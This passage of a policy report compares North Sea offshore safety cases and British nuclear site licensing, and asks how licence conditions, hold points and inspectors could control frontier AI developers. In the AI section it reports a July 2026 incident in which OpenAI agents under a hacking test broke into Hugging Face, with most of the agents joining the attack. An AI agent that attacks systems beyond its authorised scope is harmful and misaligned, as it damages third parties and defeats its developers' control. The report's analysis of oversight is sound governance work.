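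Charles Woolfson, a critic of the industry, argued that companies had effectively vetoed successive sets of regulations in negotiation with the regulator, and had used the language of "goal-setting" to keep wide discretion. Companies also reconsidered commitments in their individual safety cases. By August 1996, Baily reported, they were under pressure to cut costs and were critically reviewing some measures that had earlier seemed worthwhile. HSE's inspectors were assessing the companies' arguments for alternatives and checking whether they had carried out the remaining measures. Baily does not say how many commitments the companies had kept.

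On this evidence the dialogue was more than a formality, since it led to new equipment and the removal of a rig from British waters. But a commitment has little value unless inspectors check that it is kept. Commitments also work better when both sides know how to fix the problem, as they did with worn moorings or missing fire protection. An AI regulator that accepted a safety case on the promise of later improvements would often be relying on methods that nobody has yet shown to work.

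### The revisions of 2005 and 2015

The 1992 regulations set out seven types of safety case and required operators to resubmit their cases every three years. The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005, in force from April 2006, replaced this system with one safety case for an installation's whole working life. The operator must still get HSE's acceptance before making a significant change, but otherwise it carries out its own "thorough review" of the case at least every five years. In its guidance, *Thorough Reviews*, HSE asks operators to include people who do not run the installation, consult safety representatives and send HSE a summary within 28 days. HSE can also order a review if it suspects that the safety case no longer matches the installation.

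HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) estimates that the 2005 regulations cut the number of submissions for a typical production platform over 25 years from 16 to 6, and that inspectors could spend the saved time offshore. The regulations also involved HSE earlier in new designs. Under the old rules, some operators had submitted design safety cases too late for HSE's comments to have much influence. But under the new regulations, HSE no longer regularly reconsidered whether to accept the whole safety case.

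The 2015 regulations changed less, because the European directive behind them was based on the British regime. They added major environmental damage to the hazards a safety case must cover. They also required operators to write a corporate policy on preventing major accidents, which many operators thought had little value in Britain. Participants in HSE's evidence review, *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019), saw only "minimal improvements" over the 2005 rules, although most thought a safety case was the best way to control major hazards offshore. These participants were operators, safety representatives and regulators who already worked within the system, and Burger notes that the industry had helped to design it.

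### Documents too long to use

Burger's participants also said that safety cases were still growing and becoming harder to use. Thompson and Taylor describe documents of 800 to 1,000 pages. They blame this partly on the requirement that a safety case contain everything its readers need, since HSE's specialists in electrical systems, wells, structures and other subjects each look for different details. Operators also have to cover matters such as room temperature and washing facilities, which have little to do with explosions. The number of regulations grew from 17 in 1992 to 41 in 2015.

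The problem dates back to the first safety cases. Baily reported in 1996 that onshore project teams and consultants had produced most of them, and that offshore workers found it hard to relate them to their daily jobs. The law made operators responsible for arguing that their installations were safe, but in a survey of 1,102 offshore workers for HSE's interim evaluation, almost a quarter thought a safety case was an instruction from HSE to make improvements, and more than a fifth thought HSE wrote it.

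## Did safety cases make the North Sea safer?

Most managers and workers whom researchers questioned in the mid-1990s thought that safety cases were helping to make the North Sea safer. Showing that they were right is much harder, because major accidents are so rare that a decade without one proves little. Researchers have therefore relied on opinion, operators' own calculations of risk, and counts of smaller events, mainly leaks of oil and gas.

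### What managers and workers told researchers in 1995

HSE had planned to evaluate the 1992 regulations about two years after the November 1995 deadline for existing installations, but the commission that governed it did not want to wait that long. HSE therefore published an interim evaluation in 1995, while it was still assessing many of the safety cases. The evaluation drew on five studies, two of which HSE staff carried out from their assessment records. Researchers at the University of Aberdeen interviewed managers, surveyed costs and sent a questionnaire to workers. HSE hoped that outsiders would get franker answers, and let them choose the companies.

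The Aberdeen team interviewed managers at 16 companies that operated oil and gas platforms and five that owned drilling rigs. Nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, by prompting them to set up a formal system or change the one they had. Ten of the other 12 named the Cullen report as the main influence.

It is hard to tell from these answers how much each cause contributed. Cullen had recommended safety cases, and HSE points out that companies probably took some measures because they knew the regulations were coming. A manager who credited Cullen may have been describing an early effect of the regulations. But some companies had formal safety systems before Piper Alpha, some attributed changes to new business methods or the growth of their operations abroad, and for one the regulations were a "happy coincidence".

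Most managers thought the biggest changes since the disaster were in attitudes, procedures and management. They considered new equipment important, but said it guards against rare emergencies, whereas better management affects the work every day. The Aberdeen team had no time to check this against company documents or against what supervisors did on the platforms. It also knew little about smaller firms, because three of them could not spare managers for interviews.

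The team handed out its workforce questionnaire at heliports and on flights to Shetland. More than 80% of the workers who replied thought that managers and workers paid more attention to safety than before 1988. When asked about the rule that every installation must have an accepted safety case, 72% said it made them more confident that risks were under control, and only eight people felt less confident. Their confidence is weak evidence about the risk of explosions, especially as many of them misunderstood who wrote a safety case and what it was for.

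### What safety cases cost and what they were supposed to save

The Aberdeen team also asked the companies what they had spent and scaled up the answers to the whole industry. It estimated that companies had spent or committed £2.3–2.6 billion in response to the disaster and Cullen's report from 1988 to the end of 1995. It attributed £1.2–1.4 billion of this to the safety case regulations, near the bottom of the £1.2–2.0 billion range HSE had forecast for the same items.

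HSE's economists had forecast that, over the 15 years to 2006, the regulations would save £2.6–4.6 billion and cost £1.55–2.4 billion. Only £1.1 billion of the saving was expected to come from a lower risk of catastrophe, which is less than the lowest estimate of the cost. The regulations would therefore pay for themselves only if better management also prevented enough ordinary accidents, which made up the rest of the forecast saving. By 1995 the companies could quantify very little of the saving, although all of them told the researchers that they had gained in ways they could not measure.

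Zotov cites a later estimate by Det Norske Veritas, a Norwegian firm that inspects and certifies ships and platforms. The firm compared the actual record with the accidents that past experience would predict, and estimated that avoiding accidents had saved more than twice the total cost. The result depends heavily on which past years the firm used, and including 1988 would inflate it.

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who studies industrial disasters, doubts that anyone can do this sum. Officials can estimate how many lives a new car safety feature will save, put a value on them and compare it with the cost. Hopkins calls the first step "impossibly difficult" for safety cases, partly because a disaster is much harder to define than a road death. HSE's £1.1 billion figure depended on an estimate of how often something like Piper Alpha would have happened again, and a single disaster provides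 very little evidence for that estimate.

### How HSE calculated a 70% fall in risk

In its other in-house study, HSE used the risk figures in the safety cases themselves. Thirteen of the cases it had assessed contained enough data to compare the risk before and after the operator's planned improvements. Each gave an individual risk, which is a particular worker's chance of dying in a year from fire, explosion, bad weather, a ship collision, a transport accident or another danger of the job.

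To estimate expected deaths, HSE multiplied the individual risk on each installation by the number of people who worked there. It took this to be twice the number on board, because about half the workforce was on shore at any time. For example, one steel platform that began production in 1978 had 155 people on board, so HSE counted 310 workers. Its individual risk was 3.9 in 1,000 a year, which gives about 1.2 deaths a year. After the planned work the risk would be 0.83 in 1,000, or about 0.26 deaths a year. Across all thirteen installations, HSE found that expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a drop of 70%.

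Three platforms from the 1970s accounted for 82% of this fall. All three were already undergoing major modifications, partly for commercial reasons. The highest individual risk, 5.2 in 1,000, was on a small installation that people visited only for maintenance and repairs, and the planned work did not reduce it.

The operators and their contractors calculated these figures as estimates of risk, not counts of accidents. For the lower figures, they assumed that the planned work would be finished and would perform as intended. The operators also had a reason to reach a low final figure, because the law required them to show that they had reduced, or would reduce, the risk as far as was reasonably practicable. HSE argues that many of the errors cancel out when the same operator makes both estimates. An error that inflates both figures equally does cancel out, but an overestimate of how well a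 new fire wall will work does not.

The totals also look high compared with the industry's history. The thirteen installations employed about 8% of offshore workers. If they were typical, the whole industry should have expected about 50 deaths a year before the improvements, equivalent to a Piper Alpha every three or four years. The industry had suffered one disaster on that scale since production began in British waters in the late 1960s. This suggests that the thirteen were much more dangerous than the rest, or that the calculations overstated the danger. HSE had not tested whether the thirteen installations were representative.

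Before the regulations, HSE's economists thought a 90% fall in risk was achievable over time, and HSE called the new figure broadly compatible with that estimate. Both figures were predictions, and HSE accepted that it could get a firmer answer only from the later record.

### Fewer leaks, but when and why?

The best available record is of hydrocarbon releases, unintended escapes of oil or gas on an installation, any of which might catch fire. Wilkinson adds that ordinary injury rates are a poor substitute, because a company's record on falls and cuts does not show how well it controls the risk of an explosion.

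The most detailed analysis comes from three economists at the University of Aberdeen. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, counted 4,294 releases in British waters between 1992 and 2012, of which HSE's system classed 192 as major, 2,003 as significant and the rest as minor. They studied the trend from 1995 to 2011. They grouped installations by type, location, water depth and age, and estimated an equation of this form:

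ln(expected releases) = *a* + *b* × year + effects of type, location, depth and age + ln(number of installations)

The last term adjusts for the number of installations in each group, because a group with more of them will have more leaks. A negative *b*, the coefficient of interest, means that leaks per installation fall by a constant percentage each year, after allowing for the other characteristics.

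Leaks fell by 3.2% a year in the economists' basic model and by 3.6% in one that allows counts to vary more than chance would predict. Over the whole period this compounds to a fall of 41–44%. The paper gives the total as 21%, but this seems to be a slip, because the underlying figure is a fall of 0.21 releases a year for an average group of installations. The economists also found that installations in more than 100 metres of water had at least 70% more releases than those in shallower water, and that installations between 10 and 20 years old leaked more than those under five.

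The downward trend is uncertain. When the economists added the oil price to the basic model, the estimated decline shrank to 0.8% a year, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. In the other model the estimated decline grew to about 5%, but the margin of error still included no decline. The oil price rose during much of this period, so its effect is hard to separate from the trend over time.

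The timing also weakens the case for crediting the 1992 regulations. Acheampong and colleagues also estimated the leak rate for each year separately, and from 1996 to 2004 it stayed within 8% of its 1995 level. It then fell, and by 2008–2010 was about 40% lower. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 rate, which fits neither the trend nor HSE's published counts and looks like a data error. If safety cases caused the later drop, their effect took about ten years to appear after the 1995 deadline. They may also have brought quick improvements before 1995, but the study could not have detected these.

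All 17 years fall within the safety case regime, so the study can show how leaks changed under safety cases, but not how they would have changed without them. For that, the economists would have needed figures from before the regulations or from a country with a different system. They also had no data on what each company spent on maintenance or how HSE chose where to inspect. Their conclusion that the decline reflects the commitment of operators and the regulator to the regime's principles goes further than their results. A government planning a similar law for frontier AI could make a better evaluation possible by starting to count incidents several years before the law takes effect.

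The most encouraging figure is for major releases, the worst leaks, which fell from an average of 19 in 1997/98 to 3.6 in 2011/12, according to Acheampong and colleagues. This matters more for preventing disasters than the total number of releases, almost half of which were minor. But these are simple averages that don't account for other changes, such as Britain's oil and gas production, which had been falling since 1999.

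HSE's counts of major and significant releases were less steady. HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* gives 113 for 2001/02. HSE aimed to cut this by 10% a year, to 67 by 2006/07 and 60 by 2007/08, but the numbers began to rise again and it commissioned research. Liability Risk and Insurance's *HSE figures on offshore oil and gas leaks* reported 61 for 2008/09, the lowest since HSE took over offshore regulation, then 85 for 2009/10 and 73 for 2010/11.

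After the jump to 85, Steve Walker, who ran HSE's offshore division, said the industry "really must up its game", according to Hazards, a magazine that campaigns on workplace safety. Chance may explain some of the jump. The three counts average 73, and if leaks happened at a steady rate, a year's total would often be eight or nine above or below that. The rise from 61 to 85 is therefore weak evidence that platforms had become more dangerous, and the fall to 73 is even weaker evidence that they had improved. The drop from 113 is too large to explain by chance. The counts are more than fifteen years old, so they cannot show how safe British platforms are today.

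The figures for 2009/10 left out 17 people who died travelling to or from offshore work. An assessment of whether the job as a whole became safer would have to include them.

### Two attempts to judge the regime directly

In 2003 the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on the benefits and disadvantages of safety cases, and Wilkinson quotes its main conclusions. Vectra found good support for the claim that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards, and some organisations had never examined their operations so systematically. Opinions were mixed on whether safety cases improve a company's wider safety culture. Some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost, and in one or two cases there were suggestions that continuing to operate could become uneconomic. The review's title accurately describes the benefits as "perceived". The review supports the view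 that writing a safety case uncovers hazards, but it does not measure whether accidents became rarer.

HSE later tried to measure the effect of one part of the regime. Since 1996 the regulations had required an independent and competent person to check the equipment on which safety most depends, replacing the certificate of fitness that each installation had needed before. For HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*, researchers planned to compare the costs and benefits of the new checks with those of keeping the certificates. They interviewed people in the industry instead, because they had too little data on costs and could not separate the effect of the checks from everything else that had changed.

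This failure is informative because the question was narrow and the researchers had the regulator's support, a known starting date and a clear alternative for comparison. The effect of safety cases as a whole is harder to isolate because they arrived with a new regulator and several new sets of rules.

### Did accident rates rise under safety cases?

In a 2011 paper, Leveson claimed the opposite, writing that some industries with safety cases had experienced "much higher accident rates, such as offshore oil exploration and production". The sentence attracted attention in the United States, where officials were considering how to regulate offshore drilling after the Deepwater Horizon disaster the year before. Wilkinson replied that Leveson gave no source and that published data, for example from the North Sea, did not support her claim.

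He is right that the claim lacks support, but his own evidence is also limited, as he partly acknowledges. The HSE figures he links to begin in the late 1990s, several years after the regime started, so they cannot show whether accidents became more or less common when it was introduced. He accepts that the effect of safety cases is hard to separate from other influences, and that major accidents are too rare to provide much data. He also has a stake in the answer, as a former HSE regulator who later became the main designer of Australia's offshore safety regulator.

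Leveson may have meant that offshore oil has more accidents than industries without safety cases. In *NYTimes*, an exchange on a safety engineers' mailing list named after a newspaper article, Leveson (2014) pointed to civil aviation and SUBSAFE, an American submarine safety programme, which both had excellent records without safety cases. But drilling for oil and flying passengers involve different dangers, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the rules. Wilkinson had already objected to the submarine example in her earlier paper. She argued that detailed rules are practical for the navy because it is a single organisation running a few similar classes of boat, whereas many companies run offshore installations, which are often unique.

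By 2014 Leveson was more cautious about accident statistics. She called linking countries' accident rates to their style of regulation "dicey at best" and noted that Britain's good record on safety at work went back at least a century before safety cases. She also wrote that few objective studies had compared safety cases with other approaches, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) likewise note the shortage of evidence. Leveson's caution undermines her own 2011 claim as much as it does the claims of safety case advocates. Her other main argument, that the people who write and review safety cases tend to favour evidence that confirms what they already think, does not depend on accident rates.

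### Norway and the United States

After Deepwater Horizon, the American offshore regulator was under pressure to adopt the British system, according to Steinzor's *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011). Walker praised that system to the commission President Obama set up to investigate the disaster. Leveson, who advised the same commission, argued against the British system.

Part of Leveson's objection was about staff. In 2014 she estimated that Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as installations. Norway's regulator had about 100 people, each with a master's degree or equivalent training, to check compliance on 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. Installations range from small unmanned platforms to production complexes with hundreds of workers, so the ratios are only rough, but the gap is large. If British or Norwegian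 waters are safer than American ones, the number and quality of the inspectors might explain it. Leveson thought the United States could never hire enough people to review safety cases properly, and that a safety case regime there would leave the industry without adequate oversight.

The research on accidents does not rank the three countries fairly. Acheampong and colleagues summarise several studies of the Gulf of Mexico and Norway. In the Gulf, platforms in deeper water reported more incidents between 1996 and 2010, and an earlier study found that major platform complexes were 12 times as likely as others to have an accident or spill. On Norwegian installations between 2008 and 2014, leaks happened most often during preventive maintenance, and half of them came from the wellhead area and the equipment that separates and compresses oil and gas. Other Norwegian work links leaks to leadership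 and to how seriously workers think the company takes safety. These studies help explain why one platform leaks more than another under the same law. To compare the laws, researchers would need leak counts that use the same definition in each country and are adjusted for the size, age and depth of the installations.

Counting disasters would not solve the problem, because the result depends heavily on the years chosen. A comparison of Britain and the United States from 1989 to 2009 would leave out both Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon, and starting a year earlier or ending a year later would bring one of them in.

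Norway is also a poor example of a country that kept the old approach, because its regulations, like Britain's, mostly state goals. *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2015) describes how Norway's rules developed together with the industry, as oil companies shared design and production with many specialist suppliers. Firms working separately can jointly create a hazard that none of them notices and that nobody can assign a probability in advance. Since both countries' systems are based on goals, comparing them would tell us little about detailed rules.

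### What else changed after Piper Alpha?

Even with perfect accident data, researchers would have to allow for several other changes that began at about the same time as safety cases.

One was better equipment, including the pipeline shutdown valves that the government had already required by a fixed rule in 1989. Roughly half of what companies spent between 1988 and 1995 in response to the disaster went on the valves, Cullen's other recommendations and measures that companies chose themselves. Safety cases probably influenced some of this spending, since companies knew the requirement was coming, but they cannot explain all of it.

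Offshore safety regulation also moved from the Department of Energy to HSE, which soon had far more offshore inspectors than the Department had employed before the disaster. Advocates who say that safety cases succeeded where rules had failed are therefore comparing a well-staffed system with a badly staffed one.

The disaster also frightened companies into action. Some managers told the Aberdeen team that the shock had been the biggest reason for change. This effect should have been strongest in the first few years and then faded, so most of it would have come before the leak figures become useful. The flat rate of leaks between 1995 and 2004 is consistent with a quick improvement from the shock followed by a plateau, but also with an early gain from preparing safety cases.

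Finally, the oil fields aged. Production in British waters peaked in 1999, and lower production gives oil and gas fewer chances to escape. Ageing equipment has the opposite effect, and leaks from installations more than 20 years old rose over the two decades, especially between 2001 and 2005. Companies were also looking for ways to cut costs, and HSE noted in its 1995 study that operators were reducing crews and controlling more equipment remotely. Smaller crews reduce the expected deaths from a fire, even if fires are just as likely as before.

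## How does a British nuclear site licence control an operator, and could it control an AI developer?

A nuclear operator works under closer control than an offshore one. The conditions of its licence allow ONR to stop work at almost any stage, from pouring the first concrete to dismantling the plant.

### A licence for one company on one site

The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 forbids anyone to install or operate a reactor without a site licence. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a guide for applicants, the licence goes to a named company for a defined site and lists the installations allowed there. The company cannot transfer it, so a new operator has to apply for its own licence. The licence has no end date and can last until the site is clean.

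ONR examines the company as well as the plant. An applicant must have secure rights over the land, enough money and competent staff, and real authority over the site even if it has a parent company. ONR may also ask for a period of "shadow working", in which the applicant follows its own management rules as if it already had the licence. In 2022 ONR held back a licence for the planned Sizewell C power station in Suffolk because of unresolved questions about the shareholders' agreement and the ownership of the land. It granted the licence in May 2024, after the company had resolved both (ONR, 2024). A refused applicant has no statutory right of appeal, but it can ask ONR to review its decision-making process or challenge the decision in court.

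Most of the safety case comes after the licence. The applicant must show that the site is suitable and supply a safety case that fits the current stage, but it does not yet need the detailed report that justifies construction. In practice, the licence gives ONR the power to demand the rest of the safety case before each stage of work, whereas Buhl and colleagues put approval before the licence. ONR licensed Hinkley Point C in Somerset in November 2012 but did not give its first consent for construction until March 2017. ONR (2017) stressed that this consent did not cover all construction and that it had set hold points through to the start of operation.

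### What the conditions require

A licence normally has 36 standard conditions, and ONR can change or remove any of them. They cover matters ranging from the fence around the site to its decommissioning, and few fix technical details. The usual wording, in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), is that the licensee "shall make and implement adequate arrangements" for matters such as training or emergencies. The licensee writes the arrangements and must then follow them. ONR tells its inspectors to judge whether the arrangements are suitable and whether the licensee carries them out properly.

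Condition 14 requires the licensee to have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases for every phase from design to decommissioning, and to give ONR copies of any documents ONR specifies. Condition 13 requires it to set up a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, including at least one who is independent of its operations. ONR can object to a member and receives a full record of each meeting within 14 days. If the licensee intends to reject the committee's advice, it must give ONR its reasons.

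Conditions 19 to 22 govern how a plant is built and changed. Under condition 19, the licensee divides construction into stages where appropriate, and ONR can forbid it to start the next stage without consent. Condition 20 does the same for design changes during construction, and condition 22 for modifications and experiments on an existing plant. Both conditions require the licensee to classify changes by their importance to safety, so that a new reactor control system gets far more scrutiny than a new handrail.

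Condition 21 covers commissioning, when engineers bring the plant into working order and test it against the design. The licensee may not begin normal operation until it has finished the relevant stage of commissioning and considered a report on the results. It must also consider a safety case that takes account of changes made during construction and the test results. ONR can require the licensee to submit that safety case and wait for consent.

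Condition 23 requires the licensee to use its safety case to identify the conditions and limits needed for any operation that may affect safety. The licensee must comply with these conditions and limits, known as operating rules, at all times. For example, if a safety case assumes that cooling water stays below a certain temperature, that temperature becomes a limit. ONR can require the licensee to submit particular rules for approval, and the licensee cannot then change those rules without ONR's agreement.

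Condition 36 places similar controls on the organisation. The licensee must keep enough money and staff to run the site safely, and must control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. It must classify these changes, document why they are safe, and halt a reorganisation if ONR directs it to. A company that wanted to cut its maintenance staff by a third would have to justify the cut much as it would a change to a pump.

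### The instruments and the hold points

ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), guidance for its inspectors, lists six "primary powers" in the licence conditions. ONR uses each power in writing, and a licensee that fails to comply commits an offence.

| Instrument | What ONR does with it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Names the documents or activities that need its permission | Requiring consent before a stage of construction (condition 19) |
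| Consent | Allows an activity to begin or resume | Restarting a plant after a shutdown that ONR ordered (condition 31) |
| Approval | Accepts a document, which the licensee then cannot alter alone | Operating rules (condition 23) |
| Direction | Orders the licensee to act or to stop | Shutting down a plant (condition 31) |
| Notification | Tells the licensee that a requirement now applies | Submitting a safety case before operation (condition 21) |
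| Agreement | Allows a limited departure from a rule | Suspending an operating rule for a time (condition 23) |

ONR usually sets a statutory hold point by specifying a stage of the work, and later releases the licensee from it by consent. It often prefers a lighter method, in which the licensee's own arrangements commit it to wait for ONR at certain points. ONR's powers under these arrangements are called "derived powers" and have no statutory basis. Depending on the arrangements, ONR may release such a hold point by formal agreement, letter or email. If the licensee ignores one, ONR can use its primary powers. In December 2016 ONR required the company building Hinkley Point C to seek its agreement, a step below consent, before starting work on the pumping station for the first reactor, according to ONR's *Commencement of construction of the pumping station at Hinkley Point C*.

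Some hold points come long before there is any radioactive material on the site. ONR steps in this early because poor decisions during construction can rule out safer designs, and the licensee might later argue that a fault had become too expensive to correct.

### How ONR released one hold point

The steel pressure vessel that will hold the fuel in Hinkley Point C's first reactor is about 13 metres long and weighs almost 500 tonnes. Nobody can show that the consequences of its failure would be tolerable, so the safety case relies on very strong evidence about its materials, manufacture and inspection.

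In November 2022 the licensee, NNB GenCo, allowed the vessel to leave its French factory. ONR permitted this under its lighter procedure, and the licensee recorded 20 points to deal with later. In July 2023 ONR specified under condition 19(4) that NNB GenCo would need consent before it began installing the vessel. ONR's *LC 19(4) Consent* (2025) explains that the risks of moving the vessel would probably not have justified the requirement on their own, because they were mainly to workers and equipment. But ONR still had questions about manufacture, including irregularities in Japan Steel Works' records for some nuclear forgings. It also wanted to publish the reasons for its confidence in such an important component.

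NNB GenCo first had to satisfy itself, so a review panel, an internal nuclear regulator (a part of the company that challenges the rest) and the nuclear safety committee all considered the evidence. The committee was satisfied in September 2024. ONR's specialists then judged each of the 20 points and accepted that six could stay open until later tests. An earlier assessment of the reactor's design had left 64 findings for NNB GenCo to resolve by this stage, but ONR had let it postpone 15 of them because they depended on later work.

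ONR's *Major permissioning milestone reached at Hinkley Point C* (2024) announced the consent in December, when the vessel was already in the reactor building. ONR had clearly examined the evidence in detail, but also had to decide how much unfinished work it could accept. It published the full assessment in February 2025, so the public could read its reasons only after the installation.

### Continuous dialogue and the risk of capture

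By the time a licensee reaches a hold point, it has usually been talking to ONR for years. ONR assigns a safety inspector and a security inspector to each licensed site. For a new reactor, talks can begin before anyone has chosen a site. ONR starts with a one-day meeting, which can lead to up to ten technical workshops and a review of up to six short reports on the riskiest parts of the design.

The designer can then ask for a voluntary generic design assessment, in which ONR and the environmental regulators compare the design with British requirements. If the design passes all three steps, ONR issues a design acceptance confirmation, and its conclusions generally hold for ten years. Early assessment lets the designer correct faults before anything is built.

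ONR describes its approach as "enabling". According to World Nuclear News' *UK explains 'enabling regulation' approach*, its priorities include agreeing safety priorities with companies in light of their business plans, working constructively to resolve them, and using its legal powers in the public interest. ONR said it could take this approach most easily with companies that comply with the law.

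The danger is regulatory capture, in which a regulator can come to share the outlook of the companies it oversees and go easy on them. An inspector who has spent three years advising on a proposal may find it hard to reject. Ministers also want faster decisions. In *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*, the UK government promises that by the end of 2027 it will complete the reforms a 2025 review recommended. In September 2026 ONR and the Environment Agency told ministers how they would speed up licensing, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

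ONR warns its inspectors that engaging too early or too often can affect its independence and lead companies to assume it has accepted a draft. Inspectors should meet licensees for purposes agreed in advance and give no formal feedback on a draft safety case until the licensee submits it. A second inspector checks each formal instrument before ONR issues it.

These safeguards depend on ONR policing itself. Published assessments give outsiders a better chance of noticing regulatory capture, but ONR's reasoning about the pressure vessel suggests that the lighter procedures reveal less. ONR's legal powers also help, because a company has more reason to take advice from a regulator that can stop its project.

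### What a licence could require of an AI developer

A similar AI licence would name a company and attach conditions that applied while it was building a model as well as after release. The most obvious counterparts to ONR's hold points would come before a large training run, before staff or automated systems inside the company use the model, and before public release.

Before training, the developer would explain what it expected the model to be able to do, how it would protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and which test results would make it stop. Changing the plan costs least at this stage, as it does before the first concrete is poured at a power station. The evidence would be much thinner than for a reactor, because engineers can calculate how a reactor should behave before anyone builds it, whereas developers often discover what a model can do only by training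 and testing it. The argument before training would therefore have to rest mainly on containment and the ability to stop.

A hold point before a developer uses a model internally would resemble the commissioning stage at a nuclear plant. A hold point only at public release would come too late for incidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. OpenAI was running the test itself, so a regulator that controlled only public release would have had no power over it.

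A counterpart to condition 23 would turn the developer's safety case into limits on use. If the developer argued that a model was safe because it had no internet access, connecting it would break an operating rule. Other rules could limit how many copies work together or which customers can use its hacking abilities.

A version of condition 36, on organisational capability, would require an AI developer to have enough people to test models, secure the weights and respond to incidents. It would also cover reorganisations. Wired reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had disbanded its team on the long-term risks of AI, less than a year after announcing it. Under such a condition, OpenAI would have had to document why disbanding the team was safe, and a regulator could have halted it.

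Inspectors could also work inside AI companies, as the American Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors do at nuclear power stations. ONR's assigned site inspectors are the nearest British equivalent. Inspectors at an AI company could read incident reports, watch tests and hear from staff who disagreed with a decision. They would have to understand the work well enough to challenge it, and many people with that knowledge already work for the companies or hope to. The risk of regulatory capture would therefore be at least as great as in nuclear power.

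### Who has proposed licensing AI developers?

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI models above a certain level of capability and be able to withdraw licences. That month Microsoft published *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, which proposed advance notice of large training runs, checkpoints on the way to release and licences for the data centres that run the most capable models. Microsoft's proposal is the closer of the two to nuclear hold points.

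Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body in September 2023. Developers of advanced general-purpose models would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents to keep their licences. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) discusses requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one.

Microsoft and OpenAI, which supported these licences, would have been among the first companies to need them and could easily have afforded them. An expensive licence can also protect established firms from smaller rivals, though the two companies' support does not make the idea wrong. This protection matters less in nuclear power, where few small firms could afford to build a large station anyway. Altman later changed his position, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring approval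 before release would be disastrous.

### Two voluntary measures in 2026

On 18 August 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks some of its latest models' reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause followed the attack on Hugging Face and applied to training meant to prepare models for release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, restarting it on 28 August.

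The holds stopped work during development, which a hold point at release could not have done. But OpenAI decided when to stop, what to fix and whether it had fixed it. NNB GenCo also judged its own readiness to install the pressure vessel, but it then had to convince ONR. OpenAI had no equivalent regulator to convince and would have broken no licence condition by resuming early. OpenAI also stopped work after an incident, whereas ONR can set a hold point years ahead. When OpenAI paused training of its latest models again in September, the decision to resume was still its own. The Associated Press reported that it would do so only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

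On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

Embedded evaluators, unlike OpenAI's holds, let people from outside the company see problems as they arise. But a nuclear inspector works for a regulator that can direct the licensee to stop, whereas a company can withdraw the access it gives an evaluator under a voluntary pledge. Nuclear licensees pay ONR's costs, but the law provides for those charges and a licensee cannot hire a more agreeable regulator. An evaluator that a company chose and paid would have to worry about keeping the contract.

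Both measures are closer to NNB GenCo's internal checks than to ONR's control. Such checks could still be useful if a company gave its evaluators a formal role in deciding when a hold ends and published their advice whenever it overruled them. Similarly, ONR requires a licensee that rejects its nuclear safety committee's advice to explain why, though to ONR rather than to the public.

### A fixed site and a file that anyone can copy

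ONR can direct a licensee to shut down a reactor, and nobody can quickly start a copy of that reactor in another country. A developer can move a model's weights between data centres, and if the weights are published or stolen, an order to shut down the model will not reach every copy. Licensing data centres, as Microsoft suggested, would give inspectors a fixed place to visit but would control only the copies that ran there.

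Condition 5 of the licence requires a licensee to get ONR's consent to send most nuclear material anywhere in the UK other than certain nuclear sites, and to record the amount, the recipient and the date. An AI regulator could require consent and records for transfers of model weights. Staff at a nuclear site can detect a theft by checking their stock, but this check would not work for weights because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. The regulator would therefore depend much more on preventing theft and on logs of who had opened the file.

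The pace of AI development is another difficulty. ONR advises licensees to allow about three months for a permission. If a developer updated a model every week and needed consent each time, about a dozen more versions would be ready before the regulator had decided on the first. ONR limits such delays partly by making licensees classify modifications, so that minor ones can go ahead under the licensee's own arrangements. An AI licence could do the same and reserve consent for larger training runs, new abilities or wider access.

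That would work only if the developer could tell which changes were minor. At a nuclear plant, engineers know what each part does and can work out what depends on it. In an AI model, a short period of extra training can alter behaviour in unintended ways, and connecting an unchanged model to new tools can give it new abilities. A regulator therefore could not safely classify changes by the amount of computing they used. It would have to require tests even after apparently small changes and direct the developer to withdraw any version that failed them. Withdrawal would help only if the developer still controlled every copy.

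ONR also knew far more about the Hinkley Point C design. It had assessed the design in advance, and when it considered the pressure vessel, it could ask what NNB GenCo had learned from earlier installations of the same reactor type. A new frontier model has no earlier copies in service, and experience with the previous model may mislead if the new one is more capable.

The licence conditions on organisation would be the easiest to apply to an AI developer. A regulator does not need to understand how a model works to check who has authority to stop a training run, whether enough people are on duty to do it, or whether managers have overruled their safety committee. The law could impose these conditions before anyone agreed on how to write a full safety case for a frontier model. Similarly, ONR can license a company before seeing the detailed safety case for construction, but it does not let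 the company pour the first nuclear concrete until that case is ready.

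## How well has British nuclear licensing worked?

No British power reactor has had a major accident since Parliament introduced licensing in 1959. In a November 2025 report, a government taskforce praised the industry's safety record but called for a "radical reset" of nuclear regulation.

### What 1,500 reactor-years can prove

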